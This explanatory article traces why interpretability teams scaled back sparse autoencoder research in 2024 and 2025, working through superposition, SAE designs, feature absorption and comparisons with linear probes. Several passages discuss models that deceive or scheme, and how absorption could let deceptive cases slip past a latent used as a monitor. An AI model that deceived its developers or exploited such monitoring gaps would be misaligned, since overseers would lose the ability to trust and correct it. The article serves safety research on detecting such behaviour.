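# Why interpretability teams scaled back sparse autoencoder research in 2024 and 2025

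## Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and the hopes placed in them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a large language model into parts that people can read. In 2023 and 2024, several AI safety teams made SAEs their main approach to finding out what such models compute. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that they were deprioritising fundamental research on SAEs. They did so after linear probes, a much simpler tool, had detected harmful requests better than SAEs and other groups had reported similar disappointments. The people who led interpretability at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, left during 2025, and Apollo concentrated on evaluations, which test how AI systems behave rather than what goes on inside them.

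Both teams worked in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs from the numbers inside it. Two months before DeepMind's announcement, Apollo led a review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). It counts a network as understood when somebody can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Predicting a model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs is much harder than correcting one unwanted behaviour, and SAEs attracted people who hoped for either.

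### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every layer reads from and adds to a shared activation vector for each token, called the residual stream.

Researchers can sometimes interpret a single number in such a list, a neuron, by looking at which inputs make it large. This works for some neurons in image models, which respond to curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model at Anthropic that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one with a single meaning monosemantic.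 Individual numbers are even harder to interpret in the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture ties a concept to a position in the list. Rotating all the vectors and undoing the rotation in the weights that read them would change the numbers at every position without changing the model's output.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations rather than its own dimension. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a long vector of artificial features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The networks kept only the most important features, one per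 dimension, when most features were active at once. When each feature was rarely active, they also represented extra features, using directions that were not at right angles, which caused some interference.

Sharing neurons among features is useful because many features are rare. Language models hold facts about people of modest fame (Elhage and colleagues give several of themselves as examples), whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one such person would be inactive nearly all the time.

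Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy-model results would carry over to real models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined seven language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers they found groups of polysemantic neurons that jointly pick out a phrase such as "social security", which is roughly what superposition predicts. In the middle layers they also found neurons that seemed to respond to only one thing, such as Python code, though they thought they could not yet claim this firmly.

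### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has just two neurons, and the model has to keep track of three concepts: Korean text, legal language and computer code. For three equally important and equally rare features, Elhage and colleagues explain, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. So give the concepts these directions:

$$d_{\text{Korean}} = (1,\ 0), \quad d_{\text{law}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_{\text{code}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

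The model stores a concept by adding its direction to the activation. To read a concept back, take the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction, then replace negative results by zero. (The replacement is a function called ReLU, a standard part of many neural networks.)

| Concepts present | Activation | Dot products (Korean, law, code) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
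| Law | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Korean and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, the readings are exact, because its interference with the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are present, the reading for each is half its full strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them. This cancellation adds very little error if the three almost never occur together.

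A researcher who did not know about the triangle would look at the same layer neuron by neuron. The first neuron is at 1 for Korean and −0.5 for both law and code. The second is at 0 for Korean, 0.87 for law and −0.87 for code. Neither neuron responds only to law. The layer contains all the information, but only someone who knows the three directions can read it.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the directions

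One option is to train language models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this and gave up, because neurons kept their mixed meanings even when the model was forced to fire only one at a time. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and use an SAE to work out the directions afterwards from a large number of its activations.

Take one activation $x$. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $f$, with one entry for each latent (a latent is one unit of the SAE, which researchers hope will correspond to one readable concept):

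$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern to match against the activation. Each entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the threshold for one latent, so that a negative value silences weak matches. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original from the list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following loss small on average:

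$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many latents by adding up the entries of $f$ and multiplying the sum by $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe essentially this method as the standard one in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, before they modify it. (They subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding, a difference that $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb.) They also fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking $f$ and stretching the directions to match.

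People usually report an SAE's sparsity as its L0, the number of latents active on a token, typically averaged over many tokens. L0 is a poor training target because it changes only in whole-number steps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The loss instead penalizes the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values. This penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active, a side effect that later designs such as Gated and JumpReLU SAEs were meant to correct.

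The triangle shows what the penalty is for. Suppose training has already found the three right directions, and the input is Korean text, so $x = (1, 0)$. Latent values of (1, 0, 0) reconstruct $x$ exactly. So do (2, 1, 1), because the three directions sum to zero and adding the same amount of each changes nothing. Both sets of values have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4\lambda$ for the second, so the first, with an L0 of 1, has the lower total loss.

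The encoder is weaker than this suggests. For a text in Korean about law, the sparsest exact answer is (1, 1, 0), but an encoder that reads along the three directions returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.25. No other choice of weights fixes this, because one linear step followed by ReLU cannot get both the single concepts and the pairs right. Stronger algorithms for sparse decomposition exist, but Bricken and colleagues decided against them, partly because they worried that a very strong algorithm might find concepts that the language model itself cannot access. They also needed an algorithm that would run on billions of activations.

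### What the first experiments found

The right answer for the triangle is known in advance. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes the same kind of check, using artificial activations made from known features. A single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered those features, contrary to some of the researchers' expectations. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the report, was at Apollo by the following year.

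The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the next experiments had to judge latents by whether they made sense. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), including Sharkey, trained SAEs on two small models with 70 and 410 million parameters. To score a latent, they showed GPT-4 some text on which the latent fired and asked for a description. A language model then used the description to predict where the latent would fire in other text. The score was the correlation between these predictions and the latent's actual activations.

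On that measure, latents did far better in the early layers than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. By the final layer the advantage had almost gone, which might be due to a failing in the SAEs or in the scoring. The first five latents from one layer, listed in arbitrary order and unselected, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 was for the letter W. The one that scored −0.11 was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which did not help predict the latent's activity.

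Bricken and colleagues studied a smaller model in more depth. It had a single layer of 512 neurons, whose activations they split into 4,096 latents after training on 8 billion activations. One latent fired mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they removed the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. The closest neuron responded to a mix of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part, so anyone studying individual neurons would have missed this pattern.

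Bricken and colleagues say they picked this example because it was easy to analyse, so their broader check is more persuasive. They trained a second language model from a different random start, applied an SAE to it too, and matched each latent from the first model with its nearest counterpart in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. SAEs therefore find something that recurs between models, at least when the models are this small and similar. They left open whether a network is made of such features or the features are just a convenient description after the fact.

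These results drew researchers to SAEs. In a progress update from this period, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic science on them. But Cunningham and colleagues' scoring test compared SAEs only with other unsupervised methods, not with linear probes, which are trained on labelled examples of a chosen concept.

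### Linear probes and how to compare them with SAEs

To build a linear probe, somebody first picks a concept and collects texts labelled as having it or not. They run the language model on the texts, save the activations from one layer, and fit a linear classifier:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $w$ is a direction, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ can be used as a probability. In the triangle example, training a probe for Korean would give something like $w = (1, 0)$, and the person training it would not need to know about the law and code features.

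Training a linear probe is supervised learning, because researchers use labels to specify what the probe should find. An SAE is unsupervised. It is trained only on activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each latent means. Sharkey and colleagues draw the same distinction between reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into parts and then work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept and look for the part that represents it.

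The unsupervised approach is attractive because it can find things nobody thought to label. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only afterwards. They probably wouldn't have thought to prepare a labelled dataset for it beforehand.

Probes have the opposite problem. They find whatever separates the labels, which may not be the intended concept. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe for politicians may detect political content if it is trained to distinguish politicians' names from other people's names, or people in general if it is trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words.

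Researchers compare SAEs with linear probes on the same task by using a k-sparse SAE probe, a classifier that uses only $k$ of the SAE's latents. It adapts the k-sparse probes that Gurnee and colleagues had built on neurons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) run labelled texts through the SAE, keep the $k$ latents whose average value differs most between the two classes, and fit a logistic regression on those. Setting $k = 1$ tests whether the SAE has a single latent for the concept, while larger values allow the concept to be spread over several.

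How much a probe loses by using only a few SAE latents depends on the concept. Suppose each text is exactly one of law, code or Korean, and the target is "formal text", meaning law or code. A linear probe can separate the target using the direction $(-1, 0)$, which gives 0.5 for law, 0.5 for code and −1 for Korean. A 1-sparse SAE probe can use only one latent. If it uses the law latent, it gives 1 for law and 0 for both code and Korean, so it misses half of the target even though the SAE has recovered all three concepts perfectly. A probe with $k = 2$ avoids this problem because it can use both the law and code latents.

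The usual score for such classifiers is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; some papers write AUC). It is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off. In the example just given, with law and code equally common, the linear probe scores 1.0. The law latent ranks law examples above the negative examples but ties code examples with them, so it scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

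A linear probe can be expected to outperform an SAE on data like the training data, because the probe is trained with labels and the SAE is not. Smith and colleagues hoped that SAEs would help on out-of-distribution data, which differs from the training data. They thought a probe using the whole activation could learn accidental patterns in the training set, and that a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to do so. This was a reasonable expectation, although they later became less confident in the argument.

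### What safety teams hoped for

The most ambitious hope dates to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate. Nobody knew how to show this, and testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A complete list of the model's features would allow universal claims about the model, such as that it will never deceive. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "enumerative safety" for explaining a model's computations through a full list of its features and so guaranteeing that it will not do dangerous things such as deceive.

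Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers can't reassure themselves by searching the list of features for "deception" and finding nothing. A model that represents the world has to represent its unpleasant parts too, and it would struggle to follow a spy novel without representing deception. It would be more useful to show that no deception feature takes part in certain computations, such as those behind the model's answers to its own developers. For that, researchers would need to know how the features on the list affect each other.

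Enumerative safety would be hard to achieve with an SAE because its list of features omits whatever the decoder fails to reconstruct, which could include a dangerous computation. The feature labels would also have to stay accurate on texts unlike any the researchers examined. Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful decomposition: people can interpret when each feature is active across diverse data, each feature's downstream effects fit that interpretation, and the features together explain a significant portion of what the layer does. An SAE could meet all three and still fall well short of enumerative safety, because part of the layer's computation could remain unexplained.

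The more modest hope was that even a rough understanding would be useful. Bricken and colleagues mention monitoring a particular feature while a model runs, or changing the model's behaviour predictably by turning a feature up or down, which is now called steering. Smith and colleagues (2025) say that a decent approximation might be good enough for debugging strange failures, learning what goals and deception look like inside a model, or detecting deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. These uses don't require SAE latents to be the model's true concepts, if such concepts exist.

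The hope that SAEs give partial but real understanding also has the practical advantage of being testable now. If they do, people should be able to use them for tasks outside interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests, and do at least about as well as with simpler methods. Enumerative safety offers no such early check, because a partial list of a model's features can't guarantee that the model is safe.

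### What a team may change its mind about

A team may drop SAEs because it expects more from other methods, while still wanting to read the concepts in a model and believing this is feasible. In that case, its stated goal should stay the same, its researchers should move to other interpretability projects, and it should be able to say what would make it return to SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* makes only this narrow kind of claim, that current SAEs offer no advantage over other methods but some future form of them might.

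A linear probe reads a model's activations, so it is also an interpretability technique. When a probe outperforms an SAE, the result mostly favors one branch of interpretability over another. Losing to a method that doesn't use the model's internals, such as a second model reading the same text, would count against interpretability in general.

The belief that interpretability is harder than people thought needs evidence that does not hang on one tool. Unrelated ways of splitting up a network might all fail for the same reason. SAEs might keep improving on their own measures, reconstruction error and L0, while getting no better at anything else. Or researchers might come to doubt that a network has a fixed set of concepts to find. The plainest sign is a team that lowers its goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes his DeepMind team's move away from ambitious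 reverse engineering and towards work that it can validate on today's models. A change of tool would not have required that. (Even so, a team may lower its goal because the cheaper one turned out to be valuable, which is not quite the same as despairing of the expensive one.)

A benchmark of SAEs has little direct bearing on how hard alignment is, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. The relevant evidence concerns the models' aims and how training affects them. For example, if researchers caught systems scheming (covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and the scheming continued after training meant to stop it, that would be a reason for pessimism whether or not anyone could read the systems' activations.

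SAE research bears on alignment indirectly. Anyone relying only on enumerative safety to certify a model should think alignment harder to verify if SAEs never produce a full list of the model's features. In the same experiment, however, Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes did. They expect that developers could use probes today for cheap monitoring of frontier models, which is, if anything, good news for safety.

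Departures and reorganisations are weak evidence that people changed their minds in any of these ways. People leave for money, for a better-placed employer, or to pursue research that their old organisation is winding down. An organisation may also close a programme because it lost the researchers behind it, even if nobody changed their view of SAEs, interpretability or alignment.

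## Larger autoencoders and their known defects, 2024 to early 2025

At the start of 2024, the best results with SAEs came from small language models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on the large ones that people use. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024), posted on 19 April, reported early findings, replications and negative results. In it, the Google DeepMind team named basic science and scaling SAEs as its two main goals. Anthropic's interpretability team had also made scaling a major priority, and a group at OpenAI was training SAEs on GPT-4.

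### SAEs on Claude and GPT-4

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. For all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

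Some of the latents were much more abstract than the Arabic-script latent of the year before. One fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C or Scheme, on division by zero, and on invalid inputs to functions, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that holding this latent at three times its maximum while the model read correct code made the model invent an error message. Forcing it strongly negative on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug.

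Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. It had more working latents than Anthropic's largest SAE, which was twice the size. Many latents in large SAEs stop firing during training, and both teams counted a latent as dead if it did not fire for 10 million tokens. By that standard, 65% of the latents in Anthropic's largest SAE were dead, which left about 12 million. To reduce the number of dead latents, Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that uses dead latents to model the remaining reconstruction error. Only 7% of their latents were dead at the end of training, compared with up to 90% in test runs without such measures.

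### New penalties and activation functions

DeepMind worked mostly on the design of SAEs, starting with shrinkage, a side effect of the L1 penalty that makes latent activations too small. Suppose exactly one latent should be active, with a value of 1. If the SAE gives it the value $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, training brings the value to 0.9, so the reconstruction is too weak even though the SAE has picked the right latent.

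Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that the encoder does two jobs, deciding which latents are active and estimating how strong they are, and that only the decision needs a penalty. Their Gated SAE computes the two separately (leaving out, for simplicity, the offset they subtract from $x$):

$$\pi = W_{\text{gate}}\,x + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad f = \mathbb{1}[\pi > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{mag}}\,x + b_{\text{mag}})$$

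The gate $\pi$ switches each latent on or off, and the other factor sets its strength. The loss becomes:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}(f)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2$$

The L1 penalty now applies only to the gate. A pure on/off switch provides no gradient for training, so the last term trains the gate to pick latents that help the reconstruction. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values can't distort the real one. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as the standard design for a comparable reconstruction.

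Other designs changed the activation function. Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so training requires no sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used JumpReLU, which leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets all others to zero. They penalized L0 directly, using a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope where the true one is missing.

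| Design | Which latents are active | How training controls sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Those with a positive value before ReLU | L1 penalty on all values |
| Gated | Those with a positive gate | L1 penalty on the gate only |
| TopK | The $k$ largest | Researcher sets $k$ |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | L0 penalty |

TopK SAEs use the same number of latents for every token, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal. JumpReLU SAEs let the number vary, and on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B they gave better reconstructions at a given sparsity than Gated or TopK SAEs.

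DeepMind then released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a free set of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and for selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Few researchers outside industry could afford to train such a set, and the release let them study the method's defects across hundreds of SAEs rather than one or two.

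### Reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity

Researchers compared all of these designs by reconstruction error at equal L0 (the average number of active latents), because an SAE with more active latents reconstructs better. They trained several SAEs of each design at different sparsities and plotted error against L0. They considered one design better than another if its error was lower at every L0.

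Researchers measure an SAE's error either directly, as the distance between an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, or by putting the reconstruction into the language model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. The usual score for this damage makes SAEs look very good. It assigns 100% to the untouched model and 0% to a model whose activations are all zero at that point. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high percentage. OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate the compute needed to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction inserted, which was 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

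An SAE can also improve on this score without finding better concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could have a latent for every possible activation, and so reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token.

The triangle of Korean, law and code directions shows a milder version of the problem. With three latents, the encoder returned (0.5, 0.5, 0) for a Korean text about law, which uses two latents and leaves a squared error of 0.25. Suppose we add a latent for each pair of concepts, with the sum of the pair's directions as its direction. The six directions then point to the corners of a regular hexagon. An encoder that doubles each dot product and subtracts 1 before the ReLU activates exactly one latent, at a value of 1, for each concept alone and each pair. For the Korean law text, L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the squared error falls to zero, but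 the law latent no longer activates.

We can see the error in the triangle example because we know its three concepts, but nobody knows the true concepts of a real language model. The Google DeepMind team tried to get around this by using artificial models whose workings it already knew. It used Tracr, a tool that compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, but compressing those models without changing the underlying algorithm seemed very hard. It also tried a tiny network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, but the network turned out to be too simple to stand in for a language model.

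Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had the same difficulty. They found the training loss a useful proxy for interpretability, because SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that it was the best proxy. In one experiment, a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, improved the proxy measures but made the latents less interpretable, for reasons they did not know.

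To evaluate Gated SAEs, DeepMind team members and colleagues rated 342 latents as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not, without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, they rated Gated latents 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Despite the large gain on the score, Gated latents were at best slightly easier to interpret.

### Feature splitting and absorption

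As SAEs grow, more specific latents tend to replace general ones. Researchers call this feature splitting, and scaling can't remove it because larger SAEs split features more. A "San Francisco" latent in Anthropic's smallest SAE became two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. An SAE with enough latents can reconstruct a text about Alcatraz more accurately with a latent for Alcatraz than with one for the whole city.

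Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, were not very concerned about splitting. In one Gemma Scope SAE they found separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Both were easy to identify, and for some purposes two latents may be more useful than one. Still, whether an SAE represents San Francisco with one latent or eleven depends on the SAE size the researcher chose.

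They were much more worried about absorption, in which a general latent goes silent on particular examples because a specific latent has taken over its job. The cause is the sparsity penalty. Take the word "short", and let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the rest of what the model represents about the word. Suppose both have length one and are at right angles. The activation is $s + t$, and an SAE can reconstruct it perfectly in either of two ways:

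- With a latent for $s$ and a latent for $t$, both at 1. The L1 penalty is $2\lambda$.
- With a single latent in the direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$, at a value of $\sqrt{2}$. The penalty is about $1.41\lambda$.

Using the single latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, provided the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short". The encoder can easily ensure this by taking the dot product with $s - t$, which gives 1 for other words starting with S and 0 for "short". Chanin and colleagues saw this happen in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed one feature so that it occurred only alongside a second, the SAE merged the two directions into one latent, and the second feature's latent no longer fired when both features were present.

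The researchers then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It did not fire on "short", but a latent for that word did. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. When the researchers excluded its small "starts with S" component, removing the rest had no significant effect.

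Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including TopK SAEs and ones they trained on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, which the field was moving toward. Their count is likely too low because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. Their method also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, later replaced the removal experiments with a measure based on how far the latents point along a probe's direction.

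This is a problem for safety because a researcher could find a latent that fires on many examples of deception, use it as a monitor, and never learn about the cases that a more specific latent had absorbed. Chanin and colleagues thought that adjusting size or sparsity would not solve this, because the incentive for absorption exists whenever one concept implies another. They suggested penalties that account for hierarchy as a possible solution. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, were one later attempt, and *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter test to evaluate a hierarchical design.

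Latents can also fire on unrelated text. The strongest activations of Claude 3 Sonnet's most famous latent, for the Golden Gate Bridge, were nearly all on references to the bridge. But *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that most of the time the latent fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged that weak activations are less specific, and argued that the strong ones matter most for the model's behavior. That is a reasonable defence of the label when the latent is used for steering, but a weaker one when it is used as a detector.

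### Divisible latents and concepts that are not directions

In 2024, Bart Bussmann and colleagues, including Nanda and Sharkey, tried to split SAE latents into simpler ones, which should be impossible if latents are the basic units of a model's representations. Each latent has a direction in the decoder, and because that direction is a vector, they could train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on these directions. According to Chanin and colleagues, the meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

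A meta-SAE can show that latents are divisible without showing that its own latents are any more fundamental. In the hexagon, the "Korean law" direction is the sum of the Korean and law directions, so it looks like a compound. But the Korean direction is also the sum of "Korean law" and "Korean code". Somebody who had only the six directions could take either set of three as basic and build the other from it. Chanin and colleagues hoped that an extension of meta-SAEs might reduce absorption.

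SAEs also assume that each concept is a single direction, which may be false. Suppose a model arranged the days of the week around a circle in two dimensions. An SAE could give each day its own latent and reconstruct all seven perfectly. But no latent would correspond to the circle, and a researcher examining the latents one at a time would miss that the model places Sunday next to Monday. Joshua Engels and colleagues make the general claim in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls multidimensional concepts quite plausible, and describes the whole theory of features and superposition as useful but not well tested.

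More latents would not help, since they would only cut the circle into finer pieces. The standard decoder has one column per latent, so dropping the assumption that each feature is a single direction means changing the method. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses subspaces instead.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Anthropic's researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. The missing ones may simply have been too rare. When the researchers checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept's chance of having its own latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one in $N$, where $N$ is the number of live latents. A concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would therefore need an SAE with something like a billion live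 latents. (Without its own latent, a concept may still be recoverable from a combination. "Large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.)

Templeton and colleagues thought their list of Claude 3 Sonnet's features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model itself, so they concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

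OpenAI's results suggest that some of the error would remain at any cost. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. With $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, it is:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

The first exponential shrinks as $n$ grows, and the second doesn't contain $n$. With $k = 128$ and 16 million latents, they are about 0.05 and 0.18, so roughly three quarters of the remaining error would remain however many latents were added. The exact share depends on extrapolating a fitted curve, but the curve fit substantially better with a term independent of $n$ than without one.

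Gao and colleagues were not sure that there should be a term for error that remains as autoencoders scale. They suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, or some unstructured noise. Leaving out noise would be harmless, but missing structure could include whatever a safety researcher was looking for. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Engels and others which found that not all of an SAE's error breaks down linearly, and this fits the structure explanation somewhat better. If that explanation is right, the leftover error comes from the form of the SAE, and scaling won't remove it.

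### Different seeds and untrained models

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and the features it learns can depend on them. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose stated their finding in the title of their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. As the hexagon shows, when two sets of directions explain the activations about equally well, the starting weights can determine which set the SAE learns. The finding is consistent with the median correlation of 0.72 that Bricken and colleagues found between SAEs on two small models, since many latents can still have no close counterpart when the median is that high.

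How serious this is depends on why the runs differ. Each run may be finding a different part of a very large set of real concepts, in which case larger SAEs should agree more. Or the runs may be dividing up the same activations in different ways, in which case there is no reason to treat any one SAE's list of concepts as the model's own.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) challenges the main evidence that SAEs work. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a high interpretability score for its latents can't mean that the SAE found what the model learned. But the transformer still gives each word its own vector, so an SAE can find a latent that fires on one word, and a language model can describe that latent accurately.

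Researchers already had doubts about these scores. In April 2024, the Google DeepMind team considered automated interpretability useful but warned that it might introduce systematic biases. Gao and colleagues cited an example from earlier work in which the explanation "stop" scored highly for a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". They also looked at random activations and found that many of their GPT-4 latents had no single clear meaning, though they thought better techniques and more scale might fix this. In late 2025, *AbsTopK* left automated interpretability out of its evaluation, citing others' doubts about its reliability.

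This problem looks easier to fix than absorption, because it lies in the test rather than in the SAE. Researchers can run the same test on an untrained model for comparison, or change a latent and see whether the model's behavior changes as the label predicts. The code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet passed the second kind of check. A latent from an untrained model couldn't pass it, because the model has no such behavior to change.

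## Tests against simple baselines, late 2024 to early 2025

By the end of 2024, researchers had reasons to distrust both reconstruction error and automated interpretability scores. They could also judge SAEs on downstream tasks, which can be defined and scored without reference to interpretability, but hardly anyone had compared SAEs with simpler tools on such tasks. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues listed three studies in which SAEs had helped and knew of only two in which they had not.

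### Detecting dangerous biology questions

In October 2024, Anthropic published an early comparison, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet to train classifiers that separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They trained the SAEs on extra biology text to get better latents for the subject. Their baseline was a linear probe on the raw activations. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

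A prompt has many tokens, so a classifier needs some way to combine them. The simplest is to use only the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt. Max-pooling instead takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so a latent for pathogens counts even if it fired only once, near the start. With max-pooling, the SAE classifiers matched or slightly outperformed the probes on synthetic prompts. On a dataset labelled "human", the probes did slightly better.

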